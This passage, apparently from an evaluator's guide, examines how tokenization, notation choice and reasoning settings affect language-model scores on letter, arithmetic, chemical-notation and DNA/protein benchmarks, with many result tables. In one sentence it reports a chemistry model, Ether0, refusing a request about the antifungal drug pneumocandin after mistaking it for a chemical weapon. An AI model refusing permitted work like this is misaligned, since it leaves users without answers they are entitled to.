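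These models are now outdated, and the size of the effect varied even among their immediate successors, shrinking in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and growing again in GPT-4 Turbo. The 2024 figures therefore shouldn't be used to correct a current model's score. But Zheng and colleagues found a large effect of digit grouping in Llama 3.1 8B, so it had not disappeared from smaller models by 2025.

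Tokens also affect what a model has to learn. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small models from scratch to add three-digit numbers and varied the tokenization of the question and the answer separately. Models that wrote the answer one digit at a time learned quickly and reliably, however the question was tokenized, while models that had to produce the whole answer as one of a thousand possible tokens learned less reliably.

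Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the answer's tokens matter most, but in their best runs the question's tokens mattered too. When the answer used whole-number tokens, accuracy was 98.9% with single-digit tokens in the question and 85.3% with whole-number tokens. The models also wrote numbers in reverse, units first, which makes addition easier than in normal text.

Published comparisons of models seldom mention differences in tokenization. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 conference papers on mathematical or numerical reasoning and found that 83 compared models that tokenize digits differently without mentioning the difference.

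### What step-by-step reasoning changes

*CharBench* did not let its seven models show any working, and none of them was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Writing out steps can substantially improve accuracy on letter tasks. In Xu and Ma's basic test, GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly in 82.4% of words, and in close to 100% when they prompted it to reason first.

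*SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on tasks that require getting characters exactly right but need little other thought. The table shows how often the models got the complete answer right on five of these tasks. "Low" and "high" refer to how much reasoning OpenAI's o4-mini was allowed to do.

| Task | DeepSeek-V3 (non-reasoning) | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | o4-mini, low | o4-mini, high |
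|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a text from a log of keystrokes | 0% | 94% | 95% | 98% |
| Mask part of phone, card and ID numbers | 54% | 96% | 86% | 88% |
| Find a diagonal line of five on a game board | 30% | 81% | 42% | 97% |
| Restore a text with substituted characters | 70% | 77% | 20% | 47% |
| Encode and decode ciphers | 30% | 43% | 14% | 38% |

The o4-mini columns are the most informative because the model and its tokenizer are the same in both. More reasoning nearly eliminated errors on the game board but left most cipher answers wrong. DeepSeek-R1's cipher answers were very close to the correct text on average, so many of them probably contained only a few wrong characters, but such answers still fail an item that requires every character to be correct.

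Some of the remaining errors have causes other than tokenization. Hou and colleagues also saw models make mistakes by reasoning for too long. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 used more than 12,000 tokens repeating its reasoning about one row of a game board. Spelling out a string also requires copying it correctly, and Haiku 4.5's errors with forty-digit numbers show that a fairly recent model can fail to do that.

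Reasoning helped small models much less. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model did worse than its non-reasoning counterpart on most tasks. On one task, its accuracy peaked at about 2,000 tokens of reasoning and then declined. Reasoning also uses many more tokens. On the keystroke task, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 2,100 tokens per answer, compared with about 21 for DeepSeek-V3. A capability test that sets a low token limit, or asks for an immediate answer, could therefore lead a model to make errors that it avoids when it can use more tokens. An evaluator comparing two model families should record the reasoning setting and token limit for each.

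For digits, no one seems to have published a repeat of the comma experiment on current reasoning models, and Baeumel and colleagues left reasoning out of theirs. The best evidence is an older result from Singh and Strouse. When they gave GPT-3.5 solved examples that rewrote each problem with commas before adding, it did nearly as well as when the problems already had commas. Using commas only in the answer helped less. A reasoning model could probably avoid most of the grouping problem by rewriting a sum this way or adding it column by column, but it is unknown how often current models do this without prompting.

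### Laboratory arithmetic

Calculations in laboratory questions often use much shorter numbers than these experiments did. A typical dilution uses C₁V₁ = C₂V₂, where C₁ and V₁ are the concentration and volume before dilution, and C₂ and V₂ are those after. To make 10 mL of a 2 mg/mL salt solution from a 50 mg/mL stock, a person needs 2 × 10 ÷ 50 = 0.4 mL of stock and 9.6 mL of water. No number here has more than two digits in a row, so grouping digits from the left or the right gives the same tokens.

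Longer numbers are more likely to be misread. If a yeast culture has 250000000 cells per mL, a tenfold dilution has 25000000. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the left splits these into 250·000·000 and 250·000·00, which differ only in the last token, so a model can confuse them and be wrong by a factor of ten. Commas or scientific notation (2.5 × 10⁸) make the difference clearer.

Grouping digits from the left does follow place value after a decimal point, because the first digit is always tenths. Decimals can still be confusing, because 0.4 is larger than 0.375 although the tokens after the point are 4 and 375.

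Singh and Strouse tested only addition, while dilutions need multiplication and division. Dietz and Klakow describe multiplication as substantially harder for language models, so a wrong product is weak evidence of a tokenizer effect. A wrong dilution may also come from choosing the wrong formula or confusing milliliters with microliters. The evaluator can separate these mistakes from arithmetic errors by asking the model to write down the calculation before solving it. If the model writes 2 × 10 ÷ 50 and then gets the wrong volume, it set up the dilution correctly but made an arithmetic error, which a person with a calculator could correct.

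## Chemical notation items

Chemists can write the same molecule in several notations, and a model's score often depends on which one a question uses. This differs from a tokenizer effect because changing the notation changes the characters in the question, and often the information they state outright, while changing the segmentation changes only where the tokenizer cuts the same characters. Most published chemistry experiments change the notation. The ones described here used ordinary molecules such as drugs and natural products.

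### Alanine in several notations

Raja, Morris and Chai (2026) write out the amino acid alanine in nine notations in *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*. The table shows seven of them, with only excerpts of the two longest.

| Notation | Alanine |
|---|---|
| Canonical SMILES | `CC(N)C(=O)O` |
| Randomized SMILES | `C(C(=O)O)(N)C` |
| SELFIES | `[C][C][Branch1][C][N][C][=Branch1][C][=O][O]` |
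| InChI | `InChI=1S/C3H7NO2/c1-2(4)3(5)6/h2H,4H2,1H3,(H,5,6)` |
| Systematic (IUPAC) name | (2S)-2-aminopropanoic acid |
| MolJSON, one bond | `"source":"C2", "target":"N1", "order":1.0` |
| CML, one atom | `id="a3" elementType="N" hydrogenCount="2"` |

A SMILES string lists a molecule's atoms by following the bonds between them. Parentheses enclose side branches, an equals sign marks a double bond, and hydrogens are usually implicit. The path can start at any atom, so one molecule has many valid SMILES strings. Software picks one of them as the canonical string, while a randomized SMILES string follows another path through the same atoms.

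Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues (2025) explain in *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* that every SELFIES string corresponds to a valid molecule, which is not true of SMILES. But the symbol after a SELFIES branch marker gives the length of the branch rather than an atom, so `[C]` appears five times in the table although alanine has three carbons.

InChI gives each molecule a single string made up of layers. For alanine, the first layer is the formula, C3H7NO2. The next lists the bonds by atom number, and the last lists the hydrogens, so "4H2" means two hydrogens on atom 4, the nitrogen. A systematic name combines the names of a molecule's parts according to rules, and the "(2S)" in alanine's name specifies one of its two mirror-image forms.

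MolJSON and CML are explicit graph formats, which list every atom and bond. CML also gives the number of hydrogens on each atom. MolJSON, which Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026) designed for language models in *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models*, leaves most hydrogens out.

### Where tokenizers cut SMILES

Kalamkar, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Tokenization Bottleneck*, show how the Llama 3 tokenizer cuts several SMILES strings. One is methyl 4-methylbenzoate, which has an ester group, `COC(=O)`, attached to a ring, `c1ccc(C)cc1`. The tokenizer produces eleven tokens:

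`C · OC · (= · O · )c · 1 · ccc · (C · ) · cc · 1`

The token `)c` contains both the end of the ester group and the first atom of the ring. The ring's six carbons, written as lower-case letters, span three tokens.

Single-character tokens would not solve every problem, because they split Br, the symbol for bromine, into B and r, and B alone is boron (*Chem42*, 2025). Tokenizers designed for chemistry often keep such symbols whole, but many cannot represent every atom and replace some with an "unknown" token. The results in *Tokenization for Molecular Foundation Models* (2024) suggest that these unknown tokens make models less accurate. Chatbot tokenizers that start from bytes avoid unknown tokens because they can always fall back on single bytes.

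The method used to build the vocabulary also affects how molecules are cut. In *Where to Cut, How Deep*, Heidenreich (2026) compared byte-pair encoding with Unigram, which starts with a large set of candidate tokens and removes the least useful ones. Both methods used the same basic chemical symbols and training molecules. In 22 matched comparisons, they shared at most 16% of the longer tokens that either learned. Unigram also cut molecules into 29 to 41% more tokens than byte-pair encoding did.

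Even so, the two methods mostly cut in compatible places. On 80 to 99% of molecules, Unigram made every cut that byte-pair encoding made, plus others. Two vocabularies that share few tokens may therefore still cut a molecule similarly. Heidenreich trained no language models, so the comparison doesn't show whether either method leads to better answers.

### MolRepBench

Raja and colleagues built MolRepBench, which tests 16 models on eight tasks, each in nine notations. The tasks include counting atoms, estimating properties, matching a description to a molecule, and writing a molecule from a description. The two notations missing from the alanine table are isomeric SMILES, which adds information such as mirror-image form, and DeepSMILES, which simplifies the parentheses and ring numbers.

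A notation "won" for a model and task if its score was the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best. Property estimation produced four scores, bringing the total to 11 per model, and a notation could win up to 176 times. The token counts in the table are for 1,000 molecules under the Qwen3 tokenizer.

| Notation | Wins | Median tokens per molecule |
|---|---|---|
| CML | 81 | among the three longest |
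| MolJSON | 75 | among the three longest |
| InChI | 72 | among the three longest |
| Canonical SMILES | 66 | 28 |
| Systematic name | 64 | 47 (average) |
| Isomeric SMILES | 63 | 36 |
| Randomized SMILES | 38 | 30 |
| DeepSMILES | 30 | 25 |
| SELFIES | 13 | 101 |

Shorter strings did not reliably produce better scores. CML most often produced the best score despite its length, while DeepSMILES, the most compact notation, did so only 30 times. The best notation also depended on the task. All 16 models scored best with systematic names when matching descriptions to molecules, probably because the descriptions resemble parts of the names.

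The overall ranking depends on one task whose scores may be unreliable. The task asked whether two strings represented the same molecule, so guessing would give 50%, but most models scored about 25% in six of the nine notations. Such similar below-chance scores from unrelated models may reflect how the task was built or scored. CML won 14 times on this task and MolJSON 13 times. Without this task, InChI would rank first with 71 wins, followed by CML with 67.

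Turning on a model's reasoning mode did not consistently help. For example, Qwen3-30B counted atoms in canonical SMILES correctly 85.5% of the time without it and 80.5% with it. However, the prompts for this task told every model to reason step by step, so models could write out the atoms in either mode.

### Why a better notation is not a better tokenizer

Some of the largest accuracy differences between notations occur in counting hydrogen-bond donors, which are roughly the nitrogen and oxygen atoms with at least one hydrogen attached. Alanine, for example, has two. Changing the notation from canonical SMILES to CML raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 30% to 79%, and GPT-5.4-Mini's from 81% to 98%.

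| Counting hydrogen-bond donors | Canonical SMILES | MolJSON | InChI | CML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 52% | 23% | 79% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62% | 58% | 46% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 81% | 80% | 68% | 98% |

CML makes this question much easier because it puts the number of hydrogens next to each atom's symbol. With SMILES, the model has to work out the hydrogens from the bonds. MolJSON lists the atoms and bonds as explicitly as CML does, but not the hydrogens. It did not help GPT-5.4-Mini or Claude Haiku 4.5, so most of their gain from CML probably came from the stated hydrogen counts. MolJSON did help Qwen3-4B, so an explicit list of bonds may help a weaker model. InChI states the hydrogens too, but by atom number, so the model must also work out which numbers are nitrogen or oxygen.

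InChI has a similar advantage in atom counting, because its strings include the molecular formula. Phi-4 answered 42.5% of these questions correctly with canonical SMILES and 100% with InChI. Almost every model scored lowest with SELFIES, and even GPT-5.4-Mini reached only 40.5%. A model that counts every `[C]` in a SELFIES string as a carbon would get alanine wrong under any tokenizer.

Randomized SMILES is a closer comparison to canonical SMILES because it uses the same kinds of symbols, encodes the same structure and has almost the same number of tokens. Yet it won 38 times, compared with 66 for canonical SMILES. Claude Haiku 4.5's atom-counting accuracy fell from 76.5% to 67.5% with randomized strings. In another task, models had to recognize whether two strings were the same molecule with and without a hydrogen ion. Qwen3-4B scored 99.0% with canonical strings and 82.4% with randomized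 ones. Canonical strings for such a pair are often nearly identical, so a model can compare them as text. Randomizing the atom order makes this harder.

Token count can't explain these drops, but segmentation could, because reordering the atoms also moves the token boundaries. Isolating the tokenizer's effect would require changing only those boundaries, as Zheng and colleagues did with numbers.

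### Reading and writing molecules

A model may understand a molecule in one notation but fail to write it in another. Runcie and colleagues tested this with questions that required little chemical knowledge. They gave the models no tools and set the OpenAI models to low reasoning effort. GPT-5 converted 92.3% of SMILES strings to MolJSON correctly, but only 43.5% to systematic names. It could evidently read most of the SMILES strings, so many of the failures must have come from writing the names.

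They also tested reading and writing separately. To test reading, they asked for the number of bonds between two atoms in a molecule. To test writing, they asked for any molecule that met a list of structural requirements.

| GPT-5 | MolJSON | SMILES | Systematic name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: count the bonds between two atoms | 98.5% | 92.2% | 82.7% |
| Writing: produce a molecule that meets the requirements | 95.3% | 64.0% | 76.3% |

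Runcie and colleagues attribute MolJSON's advantage to its explicit list of atoms and bonds, which saves the model from reconstructing the structure. In the reading task, GPT-5 also used fewer tokens per answer with MolJSON (1,021) than with SMILES (1,854). The comparison was less fair in the writing task, because the software forced MolJSON answers into a valid list format but allowed any string as a SMILES answer. SMILES produced the largest share of invalid molecules in the conversion tests.

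Some low scores came from models not attempting an answer. Out of 2,100 requests for a SELFIES string, GPT-5-mini returned an empty answer 1,033 times and the correct molecule 13 times. Refusals can also lower scores. Raja and colleagues report that Ether0, a chemistry model, refused a request about the antifungal drug pneumocandin because it misidentified the drug as a chemical weapon. Evaluators should count empty answers and refusals separately from wrong answers.

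### Adding chemical tokens to a model

Kalamkar and colleagues added 17,795 tokens to the vocabulary of Llama 3 8B, mostly common fragments of SMILES strings. This reduced the median length of a SMILES string from 41 tokens to 10. For example, the ester group and the ring of methyl 4-methylbenzoate each became one token.

Each new token started with the same vector, an average of the existing ones, so at first the vectors held no information about what distinguished one new token from another. Kalamkar and colleagues therefore trained the model on another 16.37 billion tokens of text, half from the general web and the rest from chemistry patents, papers and datasets. They gave a second copy of Llama 3 the same kind of training but kept its original vocabulary. The table shows how often each copy's answer exactly matched the reference.

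| Task | Original vocabulary | Extended vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a reaction's product | 4.9% | 61.7% |
| Convert a systematic name to SMILES | 4.6% | 56.6% |
| Convert SMILES to a systematic name | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| Convert a systematic name to a formula | 4.2% | 9.7% |
| Convert SMILES to a formula | 11.9% | 2.6% |

The extended vocabulary made a large difference on several tasks, but converting SMILES to a formula became less accurate. That task requires counting atoms, and the longer tokens may have hidden them, although the experiment did not test this explanation. The extra training itself also worsened performance on some tasks. The average error in predicting a compound's solubility in water rose from 1.95 before the extra training to 5.42 with the original vocabulary and 5.68 with the extended one.

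Both copies had extra training, so the comparison is good evidence that a vocabulary can affect what a model learns about chemistry. It doesn't show how much of a finished model's error comes from its token boundaries. The extension also added 1,000 ordinary text tokens and special markers for chemical strings, so the SMILES fragments were not the only change.

Training can also change notation scores without any change to the tokenizer. In *MolReps*, Deng and Morris (2026) trained Qwen3-4B models to convert between notations, and average scores on MolRepBench rose by a relative 27.84%. In the text-only model's conversion test, exact matches rose from 4.0% to 75.1% for molecules that had appeared in training, but fell from 3.9% to 3.1% for new ones. The share of valid answers for new molecules rose from 20% to 58%, so the model had learned more about writing the notations than about converting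 between them.

Specialized training can improve a model's accuracy with one notation while reducing it with another. ChemDFM-v2.0 is Qwen2.5-14B with further training in chemistry. In MolRepBench, it scored 87.6% on the hydrogen-ion task with canonical SMILES, compared with 22.9% for the original model. But it scored only 27.5% at counting atoms from InChI, compared with the original's 89.5%. Further training normally keeps the original tokenizer, so two models can differ sharply in accuracy with a notation even when they split it into the same tokens.

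### When two models differ on one notation

In a real example from MolRepBench, Qwen3-30B (in reasoning mode) and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose which of four molecules matched a description. The table shows each model's accuracy on the 78 questions, where guessing would give 25%.

| Notation | Qwen3-30B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical SMILES | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| Systematic name | 91.0% | 94.9% |
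| InChI | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| MolJSON | 79.5% | 83.3% |
| SELFIES | 69.2% | 84.6% |
| CML | 24.4% | 82.1% |

The scores are fairly close except with SELFIES and especially CML. An evaluator who used only CML would conclude that Qwen3-30B could not do the task. Its other scores show that it had most of the necessary chemical knowledge, so we can infer that something about CML in this task caused the failure.

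The evaluator can't infer that the tokenizer caused Qwen3-30B's errors on the matching questions. The model counted atoms in CML correctly 99.5% of the time, so it could read the atom symbols. Each matching question contained four molecules in CML, which is a very long notation, and the model may have had trouble with the length or with connecting CML to a description in words.

As with the amber codon, a simpler follow-up question, such as how many nitrogen atoms the same strings contain, can narrow down the cause. If the weaker model fails that question too, the cause could still be segmentation or unfamiliarity with the notation. If it answers correctly, the problem probably lies in a later step.

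Equal scores may not reflect equal ability when the notation contains the answer. GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 both scored 100% at counting atoms from InChI, which includes the formula. They scored 91.0% and 75.5%, respectively, when counting from systematic names, which require the model to work out the structure.

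## DNA and protein sequence items

Biologists nearly always write DNA as a string of the letters A, C, G and T, so questions about DNA avoid most of the notation problems that affect chemistry questions. But these strings have no spaces or punctuation to guide a tokenizer, and changing a single letter can alter what a sequence does. General chatbots score poorly on many questions about raw sequences. In the one detailed analysis of their errors, most came from misinterpreting the sequence and a minority from misreading its letters. All the tests described here use harmless tasks.

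### How tokenizers cut DNA

Chatbot tokenizers learn their merges mainly from ordinary text. They cut DNA wherever a short run of bases happens to match a token in the vocabulary, as *Comparing Reconstruction Attacks on Pretrained Versus Full Fine-tuned Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) explains. The question lengths that Long, Hou and colleagues (2026) give for *GenomeQA*, a test discussed below, imply that Llama 4's tokenizer averages between two and three DNA letters per token.

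The cuts can differ between the two strands of the same DNA. The strands run in opposite directions, with A always opposite T and C opposite G. If one strand reads TGAATTCC, the other therefore reads GGAATTCA, which is its reverse complement. Both contain the same EcoRI site, GAATTC, but the merged toy vocabulary from the restriction-enzyme example cuts them differently:

TG·A·ATTC·C

G·GAATTC·A

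The site is a single token on the second strand and is spread over three tokens on the first.

Models trained on DNA often make different predictions for the two strands even when the correct answer is the same, according to *Reverse-Complement Consistency for DNA Language Models* (Ma, 2025). Penalizing disagreement during training made the predictions more consistent in all three models tested. One of these models reads DNA one letter at a time, so differences in how the two strands are tokenized can't be the only cause of the inconsistency.

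An extra letter can also shift the token boundaries after it. The effect is greatest for tokenizers that cut DNA into groups of fixed length, as those of some specialized models do. In groups of six, the earlier example string becomes CAGAAT·TCCGTG·AATTCA. With a G added at the front, it becomes GCAGAA·TTCCGT·GAATTC·A, which shares no token with the original.

Byte-pair encoding often recovers sooner. The merged toy vocabulary puts the added G in its own token and leaves the other tokens unchanged. In repetitive DNA, however, the change can spread. If the vocabulary also had a token for GAGA, made by joining two GA tokens, it would split GAGAGAGAGA into GAGA·GAGA·GA. Without the first letter, the split would be A·GAGA·GAGA, and every later boundary would fall at a different place in the sequence.

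Kim and colleagues measured this with real mutations and a byte-pair tokenizer trained on DNA. They scored how similar the tokens were before and after each mutation, with 1 meaning no change. Single-letter replacements scored 0.999, while insertions and deletions scored about 0.75. Part of the drop may come from the measure itself, because an extra letter changes the position number of every later token boundary, even where the tokens stay the same.

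### Copying, recognizing and knowing

Sequence questions draw on three skills that can fail separately. Writing the complement of a sequence mostly requires accurate copying and editing. Spotting a promoter, where a cell starts reading a gene, requires recognizing a pattern that varies from gene to gene. Explaining what a promoter does requires knowledge of biology but no sequence. Tokenization most directly affects copying and editing.

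Hou and colleagues tested this skill in *SubTokenTest* with four simple conversions. Models had to write the complement of DNA or RNA, or convert a protein between the one-letter and three-letter codes for its amino acids. The table shows how often the whole answer was correct.

| Model | Fully correct | Average tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0% | 1,555 |
| GPT-4 | 32% | 55 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77% | 485 |
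| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 3,150 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 86% | 1,447 |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 2,358 |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 98% | 3,768 |

The best models were nearly perfect, so a tokenizer that groups letters doesn't prevent accurate editing. As with the letter tasks, they used many tokens to do so.

Some editing questions also require the model to infer the rule. *On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations* (2025) gives models examples of a DNA transformation, such as reversing two bases after every three, from which they have to infer what changed. A model that can edit DNA perfectly could still score low on such an item because it failed to find the rule.

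Copying can also fail for reasons unrelated to token boundaries. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce strings exactly, including strings made up of only two symbols, such as 0 and 1. The models failed to copy a substantial fraction of the strings, and their accuracy on longer strings often fell well below 50%. In another test, with 1,000-symbol strings, models made more errors on strings with more exact repeats.

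Wen and colleagues suggest that a model copies by finding an earlier passage that looks like the one it has just written, then continuing from there. Repeats make several passages look alike, so the model can continue from the wrong one. They attribute this to how models encode each token's position. In small models trained on two-symbol strings, changing only the position encoding made copying far more reliable. They deliberately chose strings with many repeats, so ordinary sequences may cause fewer errors. But DNA often contains repeats, and two model families could differ in how well they copy them because of their position encodings.

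### GenomeQA

*GenomeQA* tests whether general models can interpret raw DNA. It has 5,200 questions, half with two options and half with four, about sequences of 6 to 1,000 letters. It puts every sequence in the prompt, whereas LABBench2 can supply a sequence as a file. Long and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1, Llama 4 and Qwen3-Max, with reasoning turned on for all except Llama 4.

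All six models beat chance on average, but not by much on the two-option questions. They scored between 56.5% and 66.3% on those, compared with 50% for guessing. On the four-option questions, averages ranged from 41.5% for Llama 4 to 60.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 25% for guessing. The table shows the range for each kind of four-option question.

| Task | Letters per sequence | Lowest score | Highest score |
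|---|---|---|---|
| Match a short pattern to the protein that binds it | 6–20 | 65.0% | 92.0% |
| Tell viruses, bacteria and animals apart | 1,000 | 52.8% | 77.0% |
| Tell promoters from enhancers, which boost a gene's activity | 400 | 36.0% | 66.0% |
| Find a protein's binding site in a longer sequence | 100 | 34.4% | 59.0% |
| Identify chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA | 1,000 | 31.6% | 37.8% |
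| Find splice sites, where a cell cuts the RNA copy of a gene | 600 | 25.8% | 33.4% |

Each model used the same tokenizer for every task, so the tokenizer alone can't explain why a model did well on some tasks and barely beat chance on others. Sequence length doesn't explain it either, because models did fairly well at classifying organisms from 1,000 letters. That task is mostly a loose-string item, since a model can do fairly well by estimating how often G and C occur, and misreading one letter hardly changes the estimate.

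Splice sites depend more on exact letters, so the low scores on those questions could partly reflect a tokenizer effect. For some of them, Long and colleagues made false examples by shuffling real sequences while preserving the frequency of each pair of neighboring letters, so models couldn't rely on simple letter frequencies. A model could therefore fail because it misidentified the letters or because it hadn't learned what distinguishes a real site.

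Reasoning improved scores, but much less than it did on some editing tasks. It raised GPT-5.1's score from 44.0% to 52.3% on four-option questions and from 58.0% to 60.8% on two-option questions. Qwen3-Max gained 4.5 and 2.0 points, respectively. If misread letters were the main obstacle, we would expect larger gains, since models can spell a sequence out while reasoning. However, the instructions told models not to restate any full sequence in their written analysis, which may have discouraged some from spelling sequences out.

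Long and colleagues also sorted 200 of Gemini 3 Pro's errors into four groups. In 47%, the model relied on a familiar sequence element and overlooked details that pointed to another answer. In 32%, it gave too much weight to the overall mix of bases, and in 8% it treated a shuffled sequence as meaningful. The other 13%, or 26 errors, were losses of character fidelity, in which the model cited letters that were not in the sequence. For example, it mistook an enhancer for a promoter, citing the patterns GGGCGG and CCGCCC, neither of which occurred in the input.

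The 13% figure is not an estimate of how many errors the tokenizer caused, because a model may invent a pattern it expects to find, whatever tokens it receives. The other groups may also include misreadings. In one base-mix error, the model relied on a "visually estimated" share of G and C, which would be wrong if it had misread the sequence. The groups also depend on the model's explanations, which may not show how it reached its answers.

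### When the question doesn't name the target

The clearest evidence of a cause other than tokenization comes from changing the question while keeping the sequences the same. Long and colleagues did this with CTCF, a protein that binds DNA and helps fold it into loops. One version asked about a CTCF binding site by name. The other asked whether the sequence was associated with forming loops or similar structures, so the model had to infer that the question was about CTCF.

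| Four-option questions | CTCF named | CTCF implied |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.5% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 67.5% | 24.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.9% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 63.9% | 27.1% |
| Grok 4.1 | 58.4% | 27.1% |
| Llama 4 | 38.0% | 24.1% |

Five of the six models fell to about chance. The tokenizer split the DNA almost identically in both versions, so segmentation can't explain the drop. The models also identified the binding sites fairly well when the question named CTCF, which means they could process the sequences well enough for that task.

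The experiment doesn't show exactly where the models went wrong. They may not have connected loops with CTCF, or they may have done so and then considered other proteins that affect folding. As with the amber codon, an evaluator could check the first possibility by asking in words alone which protein the description refers to.

### PhageBench

In *PhageBench*, Hou, Long and colleagues (2026) used much longer sequences, from 500 to 50,000 letters. Their 5,600 questions are about phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They tested eight models without tools, and the table shows three of the strongest.

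| Task | Chance | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize phage DNA | 50% | 70.8% | 70.8% | 57.9% |
| Detect contamination with bacterial DNA | 50% | 54.2% | 58.8% | 51.8% |
| Judge how complete a genome is | 25% | 43.1% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Tell whether a phage can insert itself into its host's DNA | 50% | 51.5% | 57.4% | 50.0% |
| Identify the host bacterium | 25% | 35.3% | 62.5% | 44.2% |

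The three models without built-in reasoning mostly scored close to chance. Asking models to reason step by step raised GPT-5.2's average by 3.7 points and Qwen3-Max's by 5.4, but Gemini 3 Flash's by only 0.4.

Some of the models with better scores still had serious weaknesses. Gemini 3 Flash recognized 99% of phages, but it also classified 90% of plasmids as phages. Plasmids are separate pieces of DNA that bacteria carry, and they resemble phage DNA in several ways. Because half the sequences were phages, the model's overall score implies that it was right about only 43% of the non-phage sequences.

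Sequence length affected the tasks differently. The best models recognized phages about equally well at all lengths, and contamination was easier to detect in longer sequences. Judging whether a genome was complete became harder near 50,000 letters, perhaps because the model has to compare the genome's two ends. A tokenizer that made DNA unreadable would not produce these mixed results.

Gemini 3 Flash's most common errors were false claims about which genes a sequence contained. In one case, it reported that repeated scans had found no gene for integrase, an enzyme that inserts phage DNA into the host's. It had missed the gene, so it gave the wrong answer about the phage's lifestyle. To find such a gene, a model has to locate it among thousands of letters and recognize the protein it encodes. Misreading the letters could make either step fail, but a model could also fail at either step after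 reading them correctly.

*PhageBench* lists tokenization as one of its limitations. The models it tested used their default tokenizers, which may obscure functional patterns by grouping bases according to their frequency in text. Hou, Long and colleagues suggest remedies, such as putting spaces between bases, but didn't test them, so the paper doesn't show whether tokenization affected the results.

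### The "Lost in Tokenization" claim

Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Tokenization* that models understand proteins best when given a written description and no sequence, because the tokenized sequence acts as noise. They asked six models about each protein's function, metabolic pathway, and location in the cell. Another model then scored the answers from 0 to 100 against a protein database.

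| Model | Sequence only | Sequence and description | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1 | 43.3 | 84.0 | 86.2 |
| Evolla | 59.9 | 70.5 | 74.0 |
| NatureLM | 6.8 | 38.9 | 39.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.8 | 86.0 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.3 | 87.0 | 87.2 |
| GPT-5 | 39.8 | 76.5 | 75.8 |

Descriptions clearly helped every model, but Zhuang and colleagues' results don't support their claim that adding the sequence "consistently degrades performance". DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 did slightly better with the sequence, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and NatureLM each lost less than one point. Only Intern-S1 and Evolla, two specialized scientific models, lost more than two points.

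The descriptions also contained much of the answer. Software searched a database for the most similar protein and copied its Gene Ontology terms into the description. These terms are standard labels for what a protein does, which processes it takes part in and where in the cell it is found. The questions asked for almost exactly this information. Given only the labels, DeepSeek-V3 scored 84.0, one point below its score with the full description.

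Using these labels is legitimate, because they came from a related protein rather than the entry for the protein in question, and biologists routinely infer function this way. But it turns a test of interpreting sequences into a test of interpreting labels. A model that already has the labels has little to gain from the sequence, so the comparison can't show how well it reads the letters.

In a separate test, GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B had to predict diseases from DNA mutations. Both did best when given a description of the relevant biological pathway and no sequence, so raw sequences can sometimes make a model's predictions worse. But a long string of letters might have that effect under any tokenizer, and neither test compared different segmentations of the same sequence.

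Information about individual letters can also be lost after tokenization. Evolla processes a protein with a specialized encoder, then compresses the result for its language model. When Zhuang and colleagues changed one to four amino acids, the encoder's output changed noticeably, but the compressed version stayed almost identical. Evolla could therefore fail to detect a mutation that had changed its encoder's output.

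### Tokenizers for specialized DNA models

Researchers who train models on DNA can choose a tokenizer suited to it. Their results show that the choice affects what a model learns, but they don't agree on which tokenizer is best.

Li and von Werra (2025) explain in *Tokenization with Character Resolution* why they rejected byte-pair encoding for Carbon, a DNA model. Several tokens may begin with the correct next letters, but ordinary training gives credit only for the one in the original segmentation. If the next token is ACG, for example, a model that predicts AC gets no credit, even though both letters are right. In small training runs with equal budgets, models using fixed six-letter tokens reconstructed DNA better than those using byte-pair or single-letter tokens.

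Groups of six don't have to hide the individual letters. There are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible groups, and Carbon assigns each a probability. Adding up the probabilities of all groups with a particular base at a particular position gives the probability of that base:

P(base *b* at position *j*) = sum of P(*w*) over all six-letter groups *w* with *b* at position *j*.

For example, the probability that the next letter is A is the sum of the probabilities of the 1,024 six-letter groups that start with A. Li and von Werra also use these letter probabilities in training. If the correct group is GTCCAG, ordinary training treats GGCCAG as no better than AAAAAA, but their method gives credit for the five correct letters.

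Byte-pair encoding did better in other experiments. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DNAMotifTokenizer*, trained otherwise similar models with different tokenizers, then adapted them to five sets of classification tasks. Models using byte-pair tokens beat those using fixed-length groups on four of the five sets, but were worse at finding splice sites. The results may differ from Carbon's because these tasks involve classifying a sequence rather than reconstructing it letter by letter.

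In a smaller comparison by Kim and colleagues, byte-pair encoding also beat groups of six bases overall, scoring 0.375 to 0.347 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Contrary to Zhou and colleagues' result, it was better at finding splice sites as well. A tokenizer that learned its boundaries during training scored highest, at 0.390.

Moving the token boundaries may not matter much once a model has learned to work with them. *Evaluation of Coding Schemes for Transformer-based Gene Sequence Modeling* (2025) found that changing some of the bases in test sequences modestly reduced the models' accuracy under every tokenizer. However, these models had trained on DNA, and a chatbot may have seen far less of it.

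## Cybersecurity items

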